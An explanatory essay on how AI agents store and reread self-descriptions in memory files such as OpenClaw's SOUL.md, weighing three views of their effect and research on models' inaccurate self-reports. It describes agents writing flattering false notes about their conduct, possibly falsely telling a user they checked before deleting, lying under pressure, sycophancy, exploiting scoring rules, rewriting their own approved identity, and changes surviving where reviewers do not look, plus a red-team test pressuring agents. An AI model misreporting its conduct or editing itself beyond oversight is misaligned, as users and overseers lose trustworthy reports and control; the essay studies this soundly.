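# Self-descriptions in AI agents' memory: how what an agent writes about itself affects what it does later

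## How an agent writes about itself and reads it back

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts over many steps instead of answering once. Some agents work for weeks on one person's email, code or files. They save text to disk as they work, and the software adds that text to the model's input in later sessions. Some of it describes the agent itself, including its values, its usual way of working and its past mistakes. A self-description is any stored statement about an agent's own traits, values, habits or past conduct, whoever wrote it. Because a self-description can be wrong, it matters whether a wrong one changes what the agent does next, what happens to the text once the agent is allowed to rewrite it, and whether any of this differs from a model reflecting within a single session.

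### Why the model needs files

A language model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and its context, which is the text it receives as input. Using the model does not change the weights, so when a session ends and its context is cleared, the model loses whatever it worked out. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

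The remedy is for the scaffold to store text outside the model and put it back when needed. The scaffold is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its files. Text kept this way after a session ends is called persistent memory. The context also has a maximum length, so if it fills up during a session, the scaffold replaces older context with a shorter summary. This is called compaction. Repeated summaries lose information. In an example from Du, an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly is still present after one round of summarizing but gone by the third.

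An agent with no files can still describe itself. If asked whether it is careful, it will answer from a trained self-conception, a view of what it is that training has put into its weights. Files add text that varies from one agent to the next, that people can read and change, and that can refer to what a particular agent did.

Du writes the arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

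Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x, such as a user's message. The function R reads what is relevant to that input from the memory M, and the model π chooses an action a given its goals g. Then U updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward r. U writes new entries and manages old ones by summarizing, merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting. This cycle is therefore usually called the write-manage-read loop. Because the memory shapes the action and the action shapes the next memory, an error in one can carry over into the other. Du writes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

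Some designers hard-code rules for running R and U, such as summarizing after a set number of turns. Others give the model memory tools and let it decide how to use them, or train it to decide. When the model decides, it also chooses which account of its own actions is kept.

The files hold four kinds of text. An identity file states who the agent is and what it values, and the scaffold loads it at the start of each session. A log records events, such as the agent deleting three files at 14:05. A lesson from failure describes a mistake and what to do better next time. A self-assessment generalizes from many events to a trait or habit, as in "I am thorough with tests." Logs need little interpretation, while lessons and self-assessments come from reflection, a step in which the model reviews its record and writes a conclusion about itself or its work. An identity file can be written by a person,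 a template or the agent itself, and is often a mix of all three. Nothing in a plain text file keeps the four kinds separate, so the date of a deletion, the lesson drawn from it and a judgment of the agent's character may appear on successive lines.

### Two designs from 2023

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built agents that learn from failed attempts without changing their weights. An Actor, a language model with tools, attempts a task and produces a trajectory of actions and observations. An Evaluator scores the trajectory using a simple rule, program tests or another call to a language model, depending on the task. After a failure, a Self-Reflection model uses the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections to write a short diagnosis in the first person. The scaffold adds this diagnosis to the Actor's context for the next attempt at the same task, and the cycle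 repeats until the Evaluator accepts the result. The memory holds only one to three reflections because the models they used had short contexts.

In one example from ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt it finds both objects on desk 1, takes the mug to desk 2, and fails after trying twice to use the lamp it left behind. In its reflection the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

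The useful part of the note seems to have been the lamp's location, since the agent had walked away from the lamp. Shinn and colleagues present this as an agent recognizing its mistake, but the order of steps can hardly have been the problem, because the agent again took the mug before using the lamp on the successful attempt. A reflection can evidently help even when its account of what went wrong is mistaken.

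The method did raise scores. On ALFWorld, the Evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a reflection if the agent got the same response to the same action for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agents completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, accuracy was 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. To isolate the effect of the reflection, Shinn and colleagues also ran a version on Wikipedia questions that added only the record of the last attempt. Adding the written reflection raised the score by a further eight percentage points.

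But the results depended heavily on the Evaluator. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with program tests and reflection. With reflection but no tests it solved only 52%, apparently because the agent could not tell when its program was already right and kept editing it. Shinn and colleagues list reliance on the model's own evaluation as a disadvantage of the method. On a set of online shopping tasks, they stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helping.

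Engineers still build on the Reflexion design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that keeps at most three reflections in memory and drops the oldest first. Such a small memory limits the damage from a bad note, but it also means that a Reflexion agent never accumulates much of a description of itself.

The second design keeps everything. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated small town with 25 characters, each run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character starts with one paragraph about its occupation, personality and relationships. The scaffold splits that paragraph into separate statements and stores them in a "memory stream," the same list that later holds everything the character perceives and does. The initial identity therefore has no special protection, and Park and colleagues expected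 a character's summary and behavior to evolve as records accumulated.

The stream soon outgrows the context, so the scaffold ranks the memories each time it needs some:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. A memory that isn't retrieved keeps about 89% of its recency after a day and 43% after a week. Each retrieval restarts the decay, so a statement the character keeps using stays easy to find. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is new. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The scaffold rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1,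 weights them equally (every α is 1), and puts as many of the highest-scoring memories into the context as will fit.

Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The scaffold gives the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for three high-level questions they could answer. It searches the stream with each question, then prompts the model for five insights, each citing the numbers of the records that support it. For example, entries about reading and library visits lead to the insight that a student called Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Park and colleagues call this insight Klaus's "self-notion." The scaffold stores it in the stream like any other memory, with pointers to its evidence.

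Later reflections can build on earlier ones. The prompt that Park and colleagues print includes an earlier conclusion, that Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification, in the same numbered list as plain observations. A person could use the pointers to trace the conclusion back, but the model receives it as one sentence among many.

Park and colleagues tested the design by having 100 people rank characters' answers to interview questions, including questions about the characters themselves, by how believable they were. Observation, planning and reflection all contributed to believability. Believability was a sensible target for a simulated town, but it differs from accuracy. The common errors the researchers report include "fabricated embellishments" to a character's memory.

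### A current case: OpenClaw's files

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord and lets it act on a computer between conversations as well as during them. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, describes the scaffold as plain text that the agent can read, edit and extend. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, both official documentation, give this layout:

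| File | What it holds | When the scaffold loads it | Where the text mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every session | A template, then the user and the agent |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, style, emoji | Start of a session | A one-time setup conversation |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, rules for using memory, notes on local tools | Every session | A template, then the user and the agent |
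| USER.md | The user's preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters | What the agent learns about the user |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions, short summaries | Start of a private session, never in group chats | The agent and a background process |
| memory/ (one file per day) | Detailed notes and observations | Today's and yesterday's when the user starts afresh; older ones through search | The agent |

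The user can edit the main files in a settings panel. The agent can edit them with the same tools it uses on any other file, unless the user has confined it to a sandbox without write access. The model may not receive everything on disk, because by default the scaffold cuts most files at 20,000 characters each and 60,000 in total.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for a new agent's identity file, includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh" and "This file is yours to evolve." It also includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, which the agent may edit like the rest of the file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends keeping the file short and devoting it to voice, with working rules in AGENTS.md. The template separates the two less strictly, since it also tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. The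 guide also supplies a prompt that users can give the agent to have it rewrite its own SOUL.md, so a change that the user wanted may still be in the agent's words.

Two automatic processes add to the memory files. Shortly before compaction, the scaffold runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to the day's notes. On a schedule, a background process that OpenClaw calls "dreaming" moves selected notes into MEMORY.md. A note qualifies only if it passes thresholds for its score, how often searches have recalled it and how varied those searches were, and if it comes from the owner or the agent rather than an untrusted source. These filters defend against text planted by outsiders but offer little protection against the agent's own mistakes about itself, because OpenClaw lists no check that compares a statement about the agent's habits with a count of what the agent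 did.

OpenClaw also states that memory "does not enforce policy." The model may or may not act on a note about needing approval, so users who want an enforced limit have to set one in the program's approval settings. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, has its own SOUL.md and can import OpenClaw's, so a self-description can stay in use after a user stops using OpenClaw.

### One note, followed through the loop

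All these designs have five steps: the agent acts, reflects on its behavior, stores a note about itself, reloads the note, and acts again. An invented example shows where this can go wrong.

Suppose an OpenClaw agent deletes something five times while tidying a user's disk for a day. Before two of the deletions, it lists the folder and confirms that a backup exists. It makes the other three without checking, and luckily nothing of value is lost. The agent's disposition, meaning what it tends to do as measured from its behavior, is to check before two in five deletions, though five cases are very little evidence.

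In the evening the context is nearly full, and the scaffold prompts the agent to save what matters. The agent writes, "I always check before deleting." This could be an honest mistake. The two checks produced folder listings and remarks, while the three deletions without a check left almost no text, so an earlier round of compaction may have kept only the checks. Or the agent may have had all five cases in its context and written what a careful assistant would be expected to write.

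The sentence goes into the day's notes, next to a log of the five deletions. Some days later the background process promotes it to MEMORY.md, or the agent adds it to SOUL.md as a trait. The log stays in the day's notes, and from the third day on the scaffold no longer loads it by default. The model then receives the conclusion without the evidence, unless it searches for the log. A sentence in MEMORY.md is absent from group chats, whereas one in SOUL.md is present in every session. OpenClaw also treats SOUL.md as high-priority instructions, so a sentence the agent wrote as a report appears there among the model's instructions.

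A week later, the user asks the agent to delete an old project. With "I always check before deleting" in its context, the agent might check, which would make the note more accurate than when it was written. It might delete the project without checking and tell the user that it had checked. Or it might do what it would have done without the note. Reading the file can't show which of these happens, so someone has to compare the agent's deletions with the note in place and with it removed.

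Over many rounds of rewriting, the sentence may change as well, perhaps into "I am meticulous with data." Gradual change like this is called drift. The text can drift while the behavior stays at two checks in five, or the reverse, so anyone claiming drift has to specify which one changed.

### False notes about the task and about the agent

Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account of one's own conduct, or of its causes, that is made up rather than drawn from the facts. Neurologists use the word for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events and believe them. For a language model, the word describes where the account came from and need not imply belief or an intention to deceive. The example note is a confabulation if the agent had all five deletions in its context and still wrote "always". If compaction had left only the two careful deletions, the note is a bad inference from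 a partial record. The stored sentence is the same in both cases, which is one reason it is hard to tell from stored text alone how often agents confabulate.

An agent's mistakes about its task tend to be easier to discover than its mistakes about itself. Suppose the same agent had written "the backups are on drive D" when they are on drive E. It would discover the error the next time it looked on drive D and found nothing. If "I always check before deleting" is false, the agent gets no such correction, because an unchecked deletion runs as smoothly as a checked one and produces no error message that contradicts the note. Some false beliefs about a task also go unnoticed for a long time, and a scaffold that logs every tool call makes it possible to test a statement about habits. But someone has to count how often the agent checked before deleting, and none of the three designs does this routinely.

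An agent's note about itself can also change the behavior it describes, whereas a note that the backups are on drive D doesn't affect where they are. Writing "I always check" may lead the agent to check, or to stop checking because the matter seems settled.

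## Three views of what a written self-description does

People who build and study these agents disagree about what a stored sentence like "I always check before deleting" does. Some think text loaded into every session governs the agent, so changing the text changes the agent. Others think training has already settled most of what the agent does, and that the text describes this behavior, accurately or not, without changing it much. Many designers make a more practical argument, that writing down an agent's reflections makes them correctable. People can read a file, compare it with an earlier version and restore the old one, which they can't easily do with a model's weights.

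These positions can be called the constitution view, the disposition view and the correction view. They are not mutually exclusive, and Letta, a company that builds agents with persistent memory, has published material that supports all three.

### The constitution view: the text governs

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, makes the fullest argument for the constitution view, starting from a contrast with people. Someone who announces that they will be more patient still has their old habits, and it may take weeks of ordinary irritation to find out whether anything has changed. Tallam regards this gap between declaring a change and changing as useful because it leaves room for accountability and negotiation.

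An agent that loads its self-description into every interaction may not have that gap. After an edit, the next session begins with the new description in the model's context, so the agent's behavior may change at once. Tallam compares such a description to a national constitution, which describes a country's institutions but which officials also have to act on, so that amending it changes what they do. On Tallam's account, a line in SOUL.md such as "I always check before deleting" is worded as a report but works more like an article of law.

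This matters more when the agent can edit the file itself, because it then chooses the self that acts next. Suppose a company tests an agent with a cautious self-description and approves it for work on its servers. If the agent later replaces that text with a bolder one, the agent running on the servers is no longer the one the company approved. Tallam adds that human change is slow partly because it depends on acting in the world. A person who resolves to be more decisive makes some decisions, sees how they turn out and adjusts. The agent in the deletion example could go from "I check before deleting" to "I act fast and don't ask twice" in one evening, without deleting anything in between to test whether the change was wise.

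A self-description can also affect an agent indirectly. In Tallam's account, it affects what the agent notices and therefore what it stores in memory, which may in turn affect its later training data. An agent with "careful" in its identity file might record its checks as typical of it and leave out the deletions it made without checking, so that its memory would support the description. In the extreme case, which Tallam calls "autopoietic closure," an agent's own outputs become part of the data that reshapes its weights. The agent could then become more consistent with itself while becoming less subject to outside correction.

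Some designers accept much of this reasoning and welcome the result. Letta's *The Context Constitution*, published in April 2026 and addressed to the company's own agents, says that context "determines personality and identity" and that an agent that manages its context controls its own identity. Letta wants that identity to survive even a change of the underlying model. It also tells agents not to prune too hard when saving space, because if an agent has become blunt through many small edits to its prompt, removing those lines may erase the personality. This warning makes sense only if the bluntness is mostly in the text and not in the weights.

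In its documentation, Nous Research similarly tells users to edit SOUL.md if they want to change its Hermes agent's identity. This file comes first in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the front of the context) and replaces a built-in identity. For the personality experiments in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers likewise added an identity section to SOUL.md. The file's wide use suggests that it has some effect, although people may be relying on it mainly for tone.

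Tallam's claim depends on the scaffold loading the file into every interaction and on the file directly shaping what the agent does. The second condition is the weak point, because a scaffold can guarantee that the file is loaded, but whether the file shapes behavior depends on the model. A self-description could also have a large effect without making the agent what it describes. It is fairly clear what obeying an order such as "look for a backup before you delete" would involve, whereas "I always check before deleting" might lead an agent to check less.

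### The disposition view: training decides

A model with fixed weights interprets the self-description, so the effect of the text depends on the model. Tallam also distinguishes between changing the self-description, which alters the instruction, and changing the weights, which alters the interpreter of the instruction. If a user puts "be bold" into the identity files of two agents running on different models, one may start deleting files without asking, while the other may just write shorter sentences.

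Defenders of the disposition view can also point to evidence that what models say about themselves often differs from what they do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models' answers to personality questionnaires matched their choices in realistic scenarios only weakly, and less closely than people's answers match theirs. Researchers call this the knowledge–action gap. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in records of agents' work. After statistically removing the average effects of the task and the scaffold, they identified six traits of the underlying model, such as how much it plans, that barely tracked its questionnaire scores. If a model keeps its own working style from task to task, a paragraph in an identity file has to compete with that style.

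This is good evidence that dispositions exist, but it doesn't show whether they affect behavior more than a file does. When Zhao and colleagues removed the average effect of each scaffold, they also removed the average effect of any standing instructions that came with it. A questionnaire answer also differs from a stored self-description because it has no effect unless someone puts it into the agent's later context. Tallam could reply that a description the agent never rereads would not be expected to govern its behavior.

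A further argument is that training shapes the text as well as the behavior. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated desert in which agents compete for water and can revise a written profile of their own values and moral boundaries. They warn that textual self-description, behavior and latent preferences "need not coincide," and they do not treat a newly written boundary as evidence of self-knowledge or of a stable change in values. If an agent with a ruthless character adds a rule protecting others, it may be responding to the scarcity of water. It may also be responding to the scaffold, which shows it the original and current profiles side by side and so may suggest that a change is expected. Or the rule may come from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers make a model helpful and teach it what to refuse. Ng and colleagues can't yet tell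 these explanations apart.

If post-training is the explanation, the model was only writing the sort of thing it tends to write, even if the file reads like a moral awakening. This makes the constitution view harder to test, because the same training may have produced both a cautious file and a cautious agent. Finding that agents act as their files describe is therefore weak evidence that the files cause that behavior.

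Letta's *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026) provides some of the more striking support for the disposition view, although Letta would presumably prefer that view to be false. The paper tests whether various models hold to the identity that Letta's constitution recommends. Letta broke the constitution into 17 principles, one of which is that an agent's identity should continue across different models. It gave each agent a persona, stored memories and a message history. A second model then played a hostile user who tried for up to 20 turns to talk the agent out of a principle, and a judge model decided whether it had succeeded. Letta ran every test with and without extra instructions meant to reinforce a lasting identity.

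The extra instructions lowered the violation rate for every model. But after several turns of pressure, agents that began with the recommended answers often went back to the underlying model's habits, typically describing themselves as temporary processes that would end with the conversation. Letta concluded that this self-conception "cannot be repaired with prompting alone," and says it also uses the constitution to train models.

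The test measures what agents say about their own existence under hostile questioning, not whether they check before deleting. Letta argues that an agent which expects to end will plan badly and neglect its commitments, but the violation rates come from judged conversations and don't measure either. Some of the violations were also arguably correct. One agent eventually denied that its memories came from its own past conversations, and the denial was at least literally true, because Letta had inserted those memories for the test. The test does support the narrower claim that a self-conception from training can persist despite text that contradicts it.

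Tallam accepts much of the disposition view. Tallam writes that post-training now often outweighs shallow edits to a self-description, which is why plain text instructions don't usually override deeply trained safety behavior. Tallam divides an agent into five parts and, in a set of illustrative ratings, gives the self-description the least influence on behavior, below memory and well below the weights. But Tallam regards this ranking as temporary, because an agent that could retrain itself might overwrite the trained behavior that now constrains it. Models may also be getting better at following their system prompts, which would make identity files matter more. In Letta's test, the extra instructions most helped GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, which were among the newest models at the time. GPT 5.5 did worse than GPT 5.4 without the instructions and better with them.

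On a milder view, the written profile is a small part of the agent, but the rest isn't all in the weights. *Synergy* (2026), which describes an agent designed to work with other agents online, treats the profile as a public statement of who the agent is supposed to be, and as "not equivalent to the whole agent." The agent also has its memories, its skills, the things it maintains and the other agents it knows. The designers deliberately store its experience apart from its self-description. On this view, rewriting the profile might change the agent very little, but an engineer could still change it a great deal by editing its other files.

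### The correction view: people can check what is written

An agent that learns from experience must currently change either its weights or its stored text. Letta argued for changing the text in December 2025. Changes to weights are opaque, and people need systematic tests to find out what went wrong. Modern models are also too large for anyone to save a full copy after every small lesson. With text, a person can read what the agent has learned, judge whether it is right, and delete it or restore an earlier version if it isn't.

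Suppose the note about deletions reads "I usually check before deleting" in March and "I always check before deleting" in April. A program that compares files will show which word changed and when, and let the user restore the old one. If repeated training had made a model equally overconfident, there would be no changed word to find. Letta has built its tools around this advantage. Its agents keep their memory in git, the system programmers use to record every change to a set of files. The agent decides which files are always in the system prompt by moving them into or out of a particular folder. Git records those moves too, so a reviewer can work out which files were in the agent's system prompt on a given day and how each was worded.

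A designer who holds the correction view can accept that many of an agent's notes about itself will be wrong, and still prefer a wrong note in a file to a wrong tendency that nobody has written down. This is a serious reason to let agents edit their own self-descriptions, provided that people can see the edits. OpenClaw's template partly meets that condition by asking the agent to report any change. The template also draws on more than one view. It tells the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, which would mean recording something already there, as on the disposition view. But it also contains orders such as "Have opinions," which would be pointless unless text could make an agent opinionated.

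But a file gets corrected only if somebody checks it, and in OpenClaw's template the user hears about a change only if the agent follows the request to mention it. The reviewer also has to know which version is right. Comparing "usually" with "always" shows that the sentence changed, but both versions are false, because the agent in the example checked before only two of five deletions. Letta acknowledges that learning in text often comes with no explicit reward or verification, and that its effects have to be observed over time. The company has since gone further, writing that models "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks," which can lead to what it calls memory rot in long-running agents.

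Tallam agrees that the self-description is easy to read and restore, but argues that restoring it may not repair the agent, because memories written under the edited description can carry its influence forward. A small experiment Tallam reports is consistent with this. Tallam also expects a stable file to lose its value as a sign of a stable agent once reviewers rely on it, because change can continue in the parts that nobody is watching. This can happen even if the agent doesn't set out to deceive. If reviewers reject bold edits to SOUL.md and ignore the daily notes, the edits that survive will be the ones in the daily notes.

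Letta also sees an advantage in being able to move stored text from one model to the next. This helps when the text is a useful lesson, but a false self-description moves just as easily, so a user who upgrades the model hoping for a fresh start may bring the old mistake along.

Some designers like the readability of an identity file but don't want the agent to write in it. In Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, SOUL.md is a file that the user edits directly, while the agent saves what it learns to memory. The documentation adds that memory entries won't change the persona. They don't change the file, but Hermes also puts memory into the system prompt, so Tallam would doubt that the agent's persona stays the same. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose file is closely related to OpenClaw's template and ends with an instruction not to modify the file. Because that instruction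 is part of the file, it protects the text only to the extent that the agent follows what the file says.

### Where the views are compatible

The easiest way to reconcile the constitution and disposition views is to apply them to different kinds of behavior. Text might govern style while training governs refusals. An agent would then be blunt because its file calls for bluntness, but would still refuse to help with a crime whatever the file contained. This fits Tallam's concession, which is specifically about trained safety behavior. It also fits Letta's test, in which agents rarely broke the principles about staying consistent with the identity in their prompts and most often broke those about seeing themselves as permanent. OpenClaw's advice to use SOUL.md for voice and another file for working rules assumes a similar division.

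But most of what users care about lies between style and refusals, such as the working habit of checking for a backup. Developers have probably trained some caution into the model, but not a firm rule about backups, so a sentence in a file might well change whether the agent checks. The views disagree most about habits like this, which are also what an agent's notes about itself tend to describe.

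Text meant to set an agent's style can also change its other behavior. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, cites research on robots controlled by language models in which persona prompts intended for dialogue changed safety-relevant navigation decisions. Xi argues that in an ordinary agent, the persona and the working instructions reach the model in the same form, so an organization can't be sure that editing one won't affect the other. It therefore has to recheck all the agent's work after every edit to the persona, freeze the persona, or accept that it can no longer reliably trace what the agent did and why.

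Xi proposes enforcing the division in software. The persona lives in one part of the system, where anyone responsible for it may change it freely. The work that alters company records happens in another part, under approval rules and a full log. A controlled connection between them lets requests and short status summaries through but keeps most data where it is. If this works, the persona text can strongly shape what happens in its own part without affecting the other, so a user could give the agent a pirate persona without changing how it files a compliance report. Xi has tried this in a pilot system for financial institutions and in a separate setup with coding agents, but claims no formal guarantee, since the separation depends on the connection being built correctly.

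The views are also compatible in a more basic way. Letta notes that models are trained to attend closely to the system prompt, so if an identity file governs an agent, it does so largely because developers trained the model to follow it. The constitution view would then depend on a trained disposition, and could be true of one model and less true of another. It is generally more useful to ask how much changing the text changes a particular behavior in a particular model than to ask whether the text or the training decides. Tallam comes close to this by asking which part of the agent dominates at the moment and how well people can observe it.

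The correction view depends on the constitution view being at least partly right. If a self-description had no effect on behavior, restoring an earlier version would change the record but not the agent. The more the text affects behavior, the more a correction achieves, and the more damage a bad edit can do before anyone notices it. Letta can therefore hold both views consistently. The correction view is harder to combine with a strong disposition view, because the file would be easy to read and restore, but doing so would make little difference. The file might still be useful as evidence about the agent, but only if it were accurate.

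### What each view predicts

Few of these writers make precise predictions, so the table gives what seems to follow from a fairly pure form of each view. Tallam's own position is more mixed than the one in the constitution column. Because of the role Tallam gives to memory, Tallam expects a restored file to bring back only part of the earlier behavior. The predictions assume that the behavior is a working habit, such as checking before deleting, since the constitution and disposition views might agree about tone and refusals.

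| Question | Constitution view | Disposition view | Correction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are self-descriptions accurate? | They may start out false but become truer as the agent acts on them. | Often not. Agents on the same model describe themselves in similar terms, whatever they have done. | Many are wrong at first. They improve where someone compares them with the logs. |
| Does the agent act on a false note about itself? | Yes. Its behavior moves toward the note and moves back when someone removes it. | Mostly not. It behaves much the same with the note or without it. | It may, until a reviewer finds the note and corrects it. |
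| What happens as the agent rewrites the text? | Behavior drifts along with the text. | The text can drift a long way while behavior stays put. Changing the model matters more than changing the file. | The text drifts, but the version history shows it early enough for someone to step in. |
| What does restoring the text do? | It restores the earlier behavior. | Very little, because the edit had changed very little. | It restores the earlier behavior, provided that someone also restores any memories that came from the bad version. |

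## Whether what an agent writes about itself is accurate

Researchers test whether models describe themselves accurately by asking a model how it behaves and comparing its answers with its measured behavior. These studies don't use notes from agents' files, but the same kind of model writes both the answers and the notes, so the answers are a reasonable guide to what the notes are likely to contain.

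### How well models predict their own behavior

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) is an unusually broad comparison. It covers nine tests of behavior, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, exploiting a scoring rule and breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. The twelve model entries are six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, each entered once with reasoning mode on and once with it off.

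Each test contains many situations, which in the test of sycophancy (giving way to the user) are academic subjects. The model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers record how often the model changes its answer. Separately, they describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across the situations in a test, averaged over models and tests. A correlation of +1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behavior, and 0 means they don't track it at all. A model that predicts the same rate in every situation scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B did this on sycophancy, predicting for every subject that it would never give way.

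Direct self-report scored +0.04, close to zero. When the models saw the exact test items and predicted their own response to each one, the score rose to only +0.24. Measurement noise limits how high any score can go, and a typical result with the exact items was about 27% of that limit.

| What the predictor received | Model asked about itself | Comparison using the same information |
|---|---|---|
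| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when the question was about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 when an outside model made the prediction |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 when the question was about AI agents in general |

### Why the question about other agents matters

A modest score like +0.24 could reflect knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave rather than self-knowledge. A model that sees a difficult question and an insistent user may predict that it will give way because AI assistants often do. Similarly, someone who predicts that they will be hungrier at noon than at ten will probably be right, but only because most people are.

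To test whether the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves, Blandfort and Pawar kept the test items but replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general." If the models had been using self-knowledge, this change should have made their predictions worse. The score was +0.28, compared with +0.24 for the original wording, a difference within the margin of error. They also scored each model's answers against the behavior of the other models. The result was +0.25, compared with +0.27 against the model's own behavior. The average behavior of the other models predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, with a score of +0.53.

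This would be unremarkable if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know on each test:

individual share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The closer r is to c, the less a model's behavior reliably differs from the average. The share was about 0.04 on a test of academic knowledge, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, so failing to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. It was as high as 0.97 on the tests with tools and company policies, where models differed a great deal but still predicted their own behavior poorly. However, the airline tests had only seven situations per model, and the models saw only the start of a long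 interaction, so part of the failure may come from the difficulty of forecasting a conversation.

Self-predictions made with the exact items did add a little information beyond the other models' average behavior (+0.12), mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that a model could produce this result by interpreting the items well, without any self-knowledge. They found no clear evidence that frontier models' self-reports were better than smaller models', though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small difference.

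Their explanation is that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. The disposition view predicts that agents on the same model will describe themselves in similar terms. In these tests, models from different companies also described themselves in similar terms.

### Reading one's own record

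An agent with persistent memory has a record of what it did, which a model answering from a bare description lacks. Blandfort and Pawar came closest to providing such a record when they showed each model its own measured rates in some situations and asked it to predict the rest, which raised the score to +0.19. When they gave the same figures to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, and told it which model it was profiling, it scored +0.28.

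Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading figures than many of the models in the study. To check, the researchers had six models read one another's histories as well as their own. Models predicted their own behavior at +0.24 and other models' behavior at +0.25, and telling a model that the history was its own made no difference. The histories helped any model that read them, whether or not it had produced the behavior.

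For an agent's memory, this suggests that another model with the same log could describe the agent at least as well as the agent could describe itself. That is encouraging for the correction view, because a reviewer wouldn't need special access to the agent. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest that an agent able to look up its past behavior could make accurate statements about itself without introspection.

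But the histories in this experiment were rates that researchers had measured and tabulated, whereas an agent's files hold whatever the agent thought worth saving. If compaction has dropped the records of careless deletions, an outside reader can't recover the true rate either. A good log could also be more informative than the table of rates, since it records what the agent did and in what order. This experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

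A model can also be trained on its record. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each of four models said yes to various families of questions about its behavior, then trained it to state those rates. They then asked the models to predict, for new categories, how far they lean toward "yes" whatever the question. Llama-3.3-70B's predictions improved from +0.46 to +0.93.

The training also changed how the models answered the questions, so a model could learn to describe behavior it no longer had. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fit its old behavior (+0.95) better than its new behavior (+0.85). Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better, even though its behavior changed the most. Researchers could measure the model again and retrain it, but the second round might change its behavior again. Gemma-4-31B came close to a stable match between predictions and behavior after one round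 because its behavior had barely changed.

The gains were also narrow. In a separate experiment, training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next response, such as the second word, from 46% to 74%. Its reports of how it behaves across situations hardly improved, from +0.18 to +0.19. An agent could therefore be good at predicting its next response and still be wrong about how it usually behaves.

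### The favorable bias

Correlation shows whether a model reports more bad behavior where it behaves worse, but not whether the rates it reports are too low. Direct self-reports understated the rate of the measured behavior by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points on a test of whether agents misuse tools under pressure.

Some of this understatement is optimism about AI assistants in general, because estimates were also too low when the question was about a generic agent. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, asking about "you" instead lowered the estimate by a further 15 percentage points, or by 9 points when the model could see the exact test items. First-person wording raised the estimate on the knowledge test, where a high rate is flattering, and had no effect on the demographic bias test, which was scored so that neither direction was flattering. Blandfort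 and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it deserves less confidence than the claims they had fixed in advance. They had predicted that models' estimates would be too low overall, and the results supported this.

The form of the answers also changed. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a generic agent. When the researchers read the answers that had changed most, the first-person ones tended to state a policy ("I would not"), while the generic ones estimated a frequency. A self-description such as "I always check before deleting" may likewise state a policy rather than estimate how often the agent checks.

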